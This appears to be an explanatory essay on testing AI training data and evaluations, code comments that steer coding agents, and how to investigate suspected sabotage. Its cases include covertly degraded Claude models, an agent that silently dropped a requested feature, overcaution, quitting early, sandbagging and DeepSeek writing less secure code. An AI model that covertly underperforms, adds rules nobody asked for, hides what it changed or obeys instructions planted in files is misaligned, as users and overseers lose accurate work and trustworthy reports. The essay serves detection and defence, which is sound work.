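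The questions should include the instructions from training and those the model will receive in live use, as well as any names, labels or phrases found in only part of the data. A tester who never mentioned Michael would have found nothing wrong with Clarke and colleagues' German-speaking student. Testers should also read some ordinary replies from both copies side by side, because a list of questions can reveal only traits that someone expected.

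If the planned model is very large, a trial on a smaller model takes less compute but gives weaker evidence. Ministral was nearly immune, so a trial on it could be misleading if the planned model is more susceptible.

Researchers are also looking for ways to find the harmful part of a dataset directly. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) describes several, including one based on signals in a model's internal activity. Another method compares several datasets for the same task. It can stop a trait from showing if only a minority of the datasets carry it, but the models trained on those datasets still learn the trait.

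#### Forecasting the result of training

Forecasting how a dataset will affect a model is quicker than running a trial. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, had an AI system read each dataset and rate how strongly and broadly it pushed a model towards misbehaviour. A statistical formula combined these ratings with the model's behaviour before training and how often each kind of misbehaviour had appeared in earlier training runs.

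About 80% of the time, this method assigned a higher risk to a case where training increased the misbehaviour than to one where it didn't. Leading models that forecast the risk directly did so only 48% to 65% of the time. The method also did better than models that were given the results of training weaker models on the same data, which is another reason to be cautious about trials on small models.

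Misbehaviour increased in about 22% of the test cases. If a forecaster caught 70% of those and wrongly flagged 30% of the others, about 40% of its warnings would be right. That is accurate enough to choose which datasets should get a trial, but not to accept or reject them.

#### Staged use

The company can introduce the email model gradually. At first, employees approve every reply before it goes out. Later the model answers a small share of emails by itself, and the share grows if nothing goes wrong. This takes staff time and delays the savings, and the company has to keep the old system running so that it can switch back.

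A long run of harmless replies makes common faults unlikely, but it provides little evidence about a trigger that no customer has used yet. Random tests of a program have the same limitation.

A company can undo a change more easily if it adds training data in batches and saves a copy of the model before each one. However, the batch added just before a problem appears may not be its source. If Clarke and colleagues' lists had arrived in two batches, the German answers would have appeared only after the harmless batch. To find the source, the company can retrain the model several times, leaving out a different batch each time. With ten batches and three repetitions for each, this takes 30 training runs.

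### Tests that models write

A company might also ask a model to write the questions for its trial. A faulty test can do as much damage as faulty training data, because the company may use the same test to approve several models.

Chen and colleagues measured 16 kinds of misbehaviour using multiple-choice questions drafted by GPT-4o, each with exactly one misaligned answer. GPT-5.4 rejected questions that were ambiguous, malformed or unrealistic. Three leading models then answered each remaining question ten times. If any of them chose the misaligned answer more than 20% of the time, the researchers dropped the question as probably ambiguous.

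That last step removes bad questions, but it could also remove a good question that exposes a real fault in one of the three models. A person should read a sample of the rejected questions as well as the accepted ones. Giving the test to models whose behaviour the team already knows would also help. For example, a test for flattery should separate an ordinary model from one deliberately trained to flatter.

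Good results on multiple-choice questions may not carry over to real conversations. Chen and colleagues used their forecasts to remove suspicious examples from a collection of ordinary conversations. On the multiple-choice test, models trained on the remaining data showed less added misalignment than models trained on the full collection. In simulated conversations with GPT-4.1, the added misalignment was 0.09 with filtering and 0.13 without it, but the margins of error overlapped.

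Test questions can also end up in training data, which makes a model look better than it is. Nong and colleagues examined 90 vulnerability datasets in which training and test examples might overlap, and found no attempt to address the problem in 49 of them. Searching for near copies takes little work if the company has the training data, but users of commercial models usually don't have it.

### Text that acts as an instruction

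A later agent that has to change the export script will probably read the comments in it. Comments do nothing when the program runs, so neither the 12 tests nor an isolated run can show how they will affect the agent.

A code comment can steer an agent just as a suggestion planted in a bug report can. If the comment contains an instruction to run a command before editing, the agent may run that command. Every other agent that opens the file also reads the comment, and some may copy it into new files.

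A person used to have a chance to notice the result, but Nong and colleagues point out that coding agents increasingly change software without anyone reviewing their output first.

A reviewer can list every sentence in the artefact that tells its reader to do something, and ask who wanted that instruction and why. They should read the raw file, because the formatted version may hide comments that an agent still sees. This takes a few minutes for a 200-line script but could take days for a large set of documents. The reviewer can also give an agent the same task on two isolated copies of the project, one with the comments removed, and compare which files it opens and which commands it runs. If the agent repeatedly takes an action in only one copy, the reviewer should find out why.

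A more dependable protection is to keep untrusted text away from the model that can act. Suppose an agent is editing an export script and needs to know which columns to export, and a document from outside the company lists them. A separate model with no tools reads the document and can return only a list of column names. An ordinary program checks each name against the columns the company allows. The agent receives only the approved names, not the document.

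If the document also contains an instruction to send the records to an outside address, the first model can't pass that instruction on through the list of allowed column names. The document can still cause the export to include the wrong columns, but only ones the company already allows. This protection is lost if the first model may also return a free-text summary, because the summary can include the instruction and the agent will read it.

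This arrangement needs an extra model call and a format for each kind of information, and makes the agent less flexible. Agents also need some of the instructions they find in documents, such as how to build a program. The team can put these instructions in a separate file that only named colleagues may change, and review each change as carefully as a change to the code.

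## Testing a suspicion that a model is working against its user

A company that uses one model for hundreds of jobs may notice a pattern that reviewing a single artefact wouldn't show. For example, the model might seem to write worse code whenever a job concerns a competitor of the model's maker. Some users would have been right to suspect this in June 2026, because Anthropic had deliberately weakened one of its models for certain work and didn't tell users when it happened.

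### Fable 5's hidden limits

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. An older, less capable model answered requests about cybersecurity or biology, and the user saw a notice. Fable 5 itself answered requests about developing cutting-edge AI models, but with its effectiveness reduced and no visible sign of this to the user. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Anthropic had described this in one paragraph of the model's 319-page system card, the developer's document on a model's tests and safeguards.

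The restriction began with an automatic filter that looked for work such as building the systems that train large models. According to the original card, quoted in Pearl's (2026) *One AI Company's 'Overcaution' Seems to Be Many Users' 'Sabotage'*, the safeguard could then change the prompt, push the model's internal activity in a chosen direction, or apply a small set of extra trained weights. The user still received an answer and could easily mistake it for the model's best attempt.

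Anthropic expected the limits to affect about 0.03% of requests, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations sent as many requests as the average customer, the limits would have affected at least 30% of their requests. They probably sent more than average, which would lower that share, but an AI developer could still have had much more than 0.03% of its own requests affected.

Anthropic limited its model because the model might speed up other developers who lacked comparable safeguards. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes a statement explaining why the limits were hidden. Users can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time, while a hidden one can cover a narrower set of requests and make fewer mistakes. This is true, but it omits that each mistake does more damage when it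 is hidden, because a user who is wrongly flagged doesn't know to complain or to use another model.

Critics included people who usually agree with Anthropic about safety. Goldman quotes Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, who said the policy strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic could still use its best model for its own AI research while holding others back. Will Brown of the start-up Prime Intellect similarly complained in The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5* that Anthropic seemed to trust nobody else to do such research.

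The policy also made the model's abilities harder to measure. Suppose an evaluator gives Fable 5 a set of 100 tasks about training systems, and it solves 40. It may be unable to solve the other 60, or it may be able to solve 70 and the safeguard held it back on 30. The evaluator can't tell which from the answers, and only Anthropic could rerun the tasks with the safeguard switched off. An outside estimate of how much the model could speed up AI research would therefore have been too low by an unknown amount. A researcher who used the model to test a good idea could also have abandoned it because the model's code was weak.

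Anthropic reversed the policy on June 10, apologised, and said it had made "the wrong tradeoff". Under the new rules, described in the June 11 version of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the apps send a flagged request to the latest Opus model and tell the user which model answered. If software calls the model directly, a flagged request gets a refusal with a stated reason. Anthropic warned that false positives might increase while it refined the filters. *Behold Mythos!* also objects to the visible limits, comparing them to Microsoft forbidding developers to use Windows to build competing applications.

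The revised card replaced the original description of the safeguard and listed the change at the front. Anyone investigating code that Fable 5 wrote on June 9 would therefore need the original card. A company can prepare by saving a dated copy of a model's system card with the record of which model wrote each artefact.

### The November accusations

Five months later, developers again began to accuse Claude of sabotage. On November 24, Pietro Schirano, a former Anthropic contractor, wrote on X that Claude models try to sabotage machine-learning research at every stage. He had built a tool that sent such work to models from OpenAI or Google instead.

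The best-known comparison came from a developer who posts as Astropulse. MadRobot's *Anthropic denies Claude secretly sabotages developers’ AI projects* (2026) describes two image models that he trained on his own artwork. He built one with Claude's help and trained it for 24,000 steps (a step is one adjustment of a model's weights). He built the other with Google's Gemini Neon and trained it for only 4,000 steps. The model built with Claude produced worse pictures despite its longer training.

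Gemini Neon then audited his other projects, and Astropulse concluded that Claude had damaged every one it had touched. Removing its changes made one program 1.6 times faster. 虎嗅网's *刚刚，A社否认“投毒AI研究”* (2026), a Chinese report on the dispute, lists three faults from an audit of the training code:

- Claude had frozen the part of the model that handles text descriptions, although the instructions said not to.
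- It had not stored the numerical form of each description as asked, so the program recalculated it at every step.
- The program repeated one stage of the calculation four to six times per step.

The difference between 24,000 and 4,000 steps is less informative than it looks. Two programs can process different numbers of pictures in a step and change the weights by different amounts, so their step counts aren't directly comparable. Most of the gap might also come from the mistake that keeps the text-handling part from changing, since a model with that fault may stop improving however long it trains. The other two faults would mainly waste time. There was also only one training run on each side.

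The frozen text handling is better evidence than the pictures, because anyone with the instructions and the code can confirm that they don't match. But it shows only that Claude didn't follow an instruction, and agents also miss instructions by accident.

The audit also has a weakness, because Gemini Neon was both the auditor and the competitor. The benchmark of altered research projects showed that auditors asked about sabotage also tend to suspect it in honest work. Astropulse could check for this by asking Claude to do the same audit on code that Gemini Neon wrote. If Claude also found "deliberate" damage and a way to make the program 1.6 times faster, the original finding would be much weaker evidence of sabotage.

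In another accusation, Jake Kozloski, the founder of the dating service Keeper AI, said that Claude had silently added rules that ignored users' stated preferences about skin tone, and had intentionally sabotaged a model that estimated IQ. Pearl describes a record that Kozloski posted, in which the agent seems to agree to add a rule about race, then removes it without reporting the removal. Many people would object to the product, but if the record is accurate, the agent didn't deliver what it had agreed to and didn't tell its user.

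### Anthropic's explanation

Edwin Arbus, an Anthropic spokesperson, replied on X that Claude "has not been trained to sabotage work". He acknowledged the hidden limits from June and called them a mistake. He also said that some of the new reports looked like what Anthropic calls overcaution, in which Claude follows rules it made for itself during a long job too rigidly. According to 虎嗅网's account of his posts, overcaution also occurs outside machine learning, and Anthropic sees it in its internal work. He advised users to ask Claude to list such rules and remove the ones they don't want.

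Overcaution explains the dating service case fairly well, since a rule nobody requested appeared during a long job. Carelessness is a more natural explanation for the recalculated descriptions and the repeated stage, because it is hard to see why a cautious model would do the same calculation four times.

If overcaution explains the dating service, the user still has a problem, because an agent that drops a requested feature to follow its own rule, and doesn't mention it, has given the program a hidden purpose, even if Anthropic never intended one. Comparing the code with the original request would reveal the missing feature.

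Anthropic also disclosed a limit on the models it announced on November 9 in *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). According to KIberblick's *Claude als Saboteur?* (2026), Anthropic said it had restricted the models' progress during training in the research skills that could most directly speed up AI development. Both models are about as good as the cheaper Opus 5.5 at tasks such as improving the design of language models or writing kernels, the low-level programs that run on AI chips. Anthropic said the limit doesn't affect classic machine-learning research, agentic programming or interpretability, and doesn't change anything while the model is running. Requests on a few narrow topics visibly pass to an older model.

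A user who asks Fable 5.2 for a kernel is not told that training limited the model's ability in this area. Customers can learn about the limit in general from the announcement, as they could from the June system card, although it was much harder to find there. In June, the system picked out particular requests and gave worse answers to them, whereas in November, if Anthropic's description is right, every user gets the same model, which is less good in certain areas than it might have been. KIberblick notes that the border of those areas is unclear, so the limit could affect work that users consider ordinary machine learning.

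A model may also produce disappointing research because it quits early. *Anthropic Denies Claude Sabotages Work* (Kowalski, 2026) reports that, according to the system card for the 5.2 models, Mythos 5.2 quit without running an experiment in 63% of research tests. A user whose project stopped this way might well suspect sabotage. The reason for quitting isn't clear from the percentage, and it would help to know the rate for equally difficult work on subjects where Anthropic has no commercial interest.

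Part of that comparison comes from a biology trial. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the card's finding that the model showed "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment" in the trial, such as citing barely relevant papers or overestimating how new an idea was. The limit on AI research is unlikely to have caused these failures. The model evidently makes poor research decisions in other fields too, so poor decisions in an AI project are weak evidence of a motive.

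### What the public evidence can distinguish

Users have at least six explanations for bad work on a sensitive subject, and several of them would produce identical code.

| Explanation | What the user sees | What would identify it |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | A message, or an answer from a different model | The reason given with the refusal |
| Hidden restriction on certain requests | A weaker answer that looks normal | The maker's admission, or the same request with the restriction switched off |
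| Limit set in training | Work no better than an older model's on some subjects | A clear lead over the older model on other subjects, but not on these |
| Overcaution | A missing feature or an unrequested rule | The point in the session record where the rule first appears |
| Poor work | Faults | As many faults when the subject is harmless |
| Sabotage | Faults, perhaps with a summary that hides them | More faults when only the stated purpose changes, plus signs of concealment |

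A user can confirm a refusal without help. KIberblick points out that software calling the model directly receives a category for each refusal, and that harmless machine learning work can also fall into the category for competing AI models. The hidden restriction in June is certain because Anthropic disclosed it. For the November cases, the public evidence consists of screenshots, individual comparisons and one small experiment, which can't distinguish between the last five rows.

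Asking Claude whether it sabotaged the work doesn't help. Several users posted exchanges in which it confessed, but Drew Breunig, the founder of Cmpnd, replied that a model will almost always apologise after a long and disappointing session, even for a good decision. A confession is no better evidence than any other explanation from the model, and an angry question makes a confession more likely.

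Anthropic can look up a session if the user sends its identifier, as Arbus asked people to do. Its records could show whether a filter triggered or where a rule came from. But Anthropic would be investigating itself, so the user should keep their own copy of the session, which they can share with an outside reviewer without Anthropic's help.

People also disagree about what counts as sabotage. Tim Sweeney, the head of Epic Games, argues that quietly degrading a model on work that competes with its maker is sabotage, unlike an open refusal. By that standard, the June restriction was sabotage, whatever Anthropic's reasons were. The standard doesn't settle whether anything similar happened in November.

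### A test with two versions of each task

Matched pairs of tasks, which can expose deliberately weak research, also work for suspicions about code. Suppose the company with the export script suspects that its agent writes worse code for competitors of the model's maker. It could run this test:

1. Collect about 100 ordinary programming tasks and write down what will count as a defect, such as failing a hidden security test.
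2. Write two versions of each task that differ in one sentence. The neutral version mentions that the program is for a furniture company, and the sensitive one that it is for a company that trains a competing AI model.
3. Run each version several times, in random order, always in a new session with the same model, tools and time limit. If the company ran all the neutral versions first, an update to the model halfway through could look like an effect of the wording.
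4. Remove the sentence from the results, along with any comments or file names that repeat it, and mix the two sets.
5. Have graders who don't know which version they are looking at count the defects. Reveal the versions only after they have finished.

The company also needs enough runs. If the defect rates are p₁ and p₂, the approximate number needed for each version is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

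The 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5%. The 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists (80% power). For a rise from 20% to 30%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.37 ÷ 0.01, or about 290 runs per version.

| Defect rate, neutral version | Defect rate, sensitive version | Runs needed for each version |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50% | about 36 |
| 20% | 40% | about 80 |
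| 20% | 30% | about 290 |
| 20% | 25% | about 1,090 |
| 2% | 3% | about 3,800 |

At $1 a run, the 580 runs for both versions would cost $580, and automatic grading could keep the rest of the work manageable. Finding a subtle effect would cost far more, because the company would need thousands of runs to notice if a model added a serious flaw to one in 100 otherwise sound programs.

Suppose the graders find defects in 58 of the 290 neutral programs and 87 of the 290 sensitive ones. The difference is 10 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 3 to 17, so chance is an unlikely explanation. If they instead find defects in 58 and 61, the interval runs from about −6 to 8 points, which would rule out a large effect but not a small one.

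These calculations treat every run as independent, but repeated runs of the same task aren't. Using the same tasks in both versions removes differences in difficulty, but the wording may still affect only some tasks. The company will therefore learn more from running 100 tasks three times each than from running 10 tasks 30 times each.

Single comparisons are especially misleading when many people make them. Suppose a model fails on 20% of tasks regardless of the subject. Someone who tries a neutral and a sensitive version of a task once each has a 0.8 × 0.2 = 16% chance of seeing the neutral version succeed and the sensitive one fail. If 10,000 people try it, about 1,600 will see this result, and the people who see nothing unusual are less likely to post about it.

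A reliable difference shows that the wording changed the quality of the work, but not why. The cause could be a hidden filter, overcaution, a deliberate aim or simple distraction, because almost any extra sentence may affect a model slightly. To test for distraction, the company can add a third version with an equally unusual but harmless purpose, such as a program for a lighthouse museum. If that version also raises the defect rate, competition with the model's maker probably isn't the cause. The company can then vary the sensitive sentence to see which words matter. It can also check whether the model's summaries describe the defects or conceal them, because concealment would be the strongest reason to suspect sabotage.

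### Du's sessions with Claude Code

Xinya Du of the University of Texas at Dallas ran a small test of this kind within days of the November posts. *Does Task Framing Change How Claude Code Works?* (2026) describes three versions of each task. The first contained only the task, the second added that the code would be used to train a new model, and the third also included a statement that no human would review it. KIberblick's *Claude-Sabotage* (2026) counts 295 sessions in the test, which used Claude Opus 5.5.

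In the main task, Claude had to write kernels that gave the right results and ran faster than the standard software. With eight kinds of program to speed up, the success rate fell from 92% in the plain version to 69% in the third version. Du then repeated the experiment with 36 kinds, and the gap shrank to 7%, with a confidence interval from 25% worse to 11% better. The second version also did worse than the third, which is odd if the wording steadily lowers quality.

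The time limit makes the first result harder to interpret. Sessions stopped after 20 minutes, and 39% of those with the third version reached the limit, compared with 5% of the plain ones. Seven of the interrupted sessions had saved a kernel, and five of those kernels were good. A tester who counts every timeout as a failure will therefore reject some work that was good but slow, so the company should record defects, time and cost separately.

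The second task was to repair a planted bug in a program that trains a small language model. Claude found the same repair in all 81 sessions. With the third version, it took 19% more steps but no more time.

Sandbagging doesn't explain these results well, because Claude did more work when told that nobody would check it. Du suggests that Claude may have spent the extra effort on checking, but doesn't claim to know. Extra steps can cost the user money, so the wording mattered even when the result was the same.

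The experiment leaves the November accusations open for several reasons. It didn't include Fable 5.2, the model with the limits on AI research. Only about 214 sessions across both runs were on kernels, or around 70 for each version. The repair task was too easy to reveal a decline in quality. In the first run, comments in the checking program mentioned the purpose of the study, and Claude might have reacted to them. No harmless task included the sentence about human review, so the extra steps may have nothing to do with AI development.

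### CrowdStrike's test of DeepSeek-R1

In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike published a larger study of the same design, which tested the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. CrowdStrike combined 50 programming tasks with 121 different wordings, some of which mentioned subjects that are politically sensitive in China. It ran each combination five times, making 30,250 requests per model.

CrowdStrike reported that 19% of DeepSeek-R1's programs contained a serious vulnerability when the prompt described only the coding task. The share rose to 27.2% when the prompt said the program was for an industrial control system in Tibet. The code was also less secure when prompts mentioned Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a religious movement that China bans. None of these details changed what the program had to do.

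The model also refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, while the Western models in the study almost always complied. In some cases it planned the program in detail in its written reasoning before refusing. A user can see a refusal and switch to another model, but would have no reason to suspect the vulnerabilities in code they received.

Anyone can download DeepSeek-R1's weights, so CrowdStrike could run the original model itself instead of using DeepSeek's online service. This ruled out a filter applied while the model was running, so any difference had to come from the weights or the way they responded to the prompt. Outside testers can't rule out such a filter for Claude because they can't download its weights.

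The Tibet figure is weaker evidence than it looks, though. Each wording had 250 runs, and if the plain version also had 250, the difference of 8.2 points is about 2.2 standard errors. That would be significant for a single planned comparison, but with 121 wordings and no real effect, chance alone would produce about two rises at least that large, on average. A rise across several related wordings is better evidence than the largest single figure. The runs also cover only 50 tasks, so unusual behaviour on a few of them could affect the result.

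If the effect is real, it may not be deliberate. CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained the model to write insecure code for particular groups. It suggested emergent misalignment, in which training a model in one narrow area changes its behaviour in others. DeepSeek has to follow Chinese rules on political content, and training the model to treat certain subjects as undesirable may have worsened its work on them in general, including code. Alternatively, the training data may contain little good code that mentions Tibet, so the word leads the model to imitate poorer examples.

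Whichever of these explanations is right, a company that works on such subjects should test the model with its real prompts and leave out political details that the program doesn't need.

A good replication would choose the Tibet wording in advance, add an equally unusual but politically neutral place, and hide both from the graders. Detecting a rise from 19% to 27.2% would take about 410 runs per version. Du's experiment used a similar method but a different model and subject, so it neither supports nor undermines CrowdStrike's result.

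### The elliptic-curve seeds

A two-version test works only if the suspect can repeat the job. For an artefact made once, decades ago, an investigator has to reconstruct how it was made. People who suspected a backdoor in some widely used cryptography had this problem for 25 years.

Many digital signatures and encrypted connections depend on equations called elliptic curves. A US government standard adopted in 2000 included several specific curves. Its designers put a long number, called a seed, through a scrambling function and used the result to define each curve. The National Security Agency (NSA) supplied the seeds without explaining where they came from.

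The scrambling was meant to reassure people, because nobody could start with a weak curve and work backwards to a seed. But the NSA could in principle have tried a huge number of seeds until one produced a curve with a weakness that only the agency knew about. The suspicion grew after leaked documents indicated in 2013 that the NSA had put a backdoor into another standard, one for generating random numbers.

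Researchers looking for the origin of the seeds followed an NSA employee's recollection that they came from a joke phrase. They tried many phrases without success, and the engineer Filippo Valsorda announced a bounty for the answer. In October 2026, Anthropic reported in *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* that an internal Claude model had found the origin in under half an hour. The seeds came from an ordinary random number generator initialized with the time from the computer's clock.

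This makes a backdoor much less plausible because it leaves the NSA so few seeds to choose from. A 160-bit seed has about 10⁴⁸ possible values, but if the clock counted seconds, a whole year would provide only about 32 million. To find a weak curve among those, the agency would have needed a secret weakness that affects about one curve in 32 million. With a free choice of seeds, it could have used a much rarer weakness, limited only by how many curves it could test. A weakness common enough to turn up in the smaller search would also be easier for other mathematicians to discover, and they have studied such curves for decades.

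The discovery replaces an unexplained choice with an ordinary procedure that anyone can repeat. In *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (2026), Valsorda confirmed that he reproduced the seeds, so accepting the result doesn't require trusting Claude, Anthropic or the NSA. The discovery doesn't prove that the curves are sound, because somebody could still have tried many clock values and kept the most useful one.
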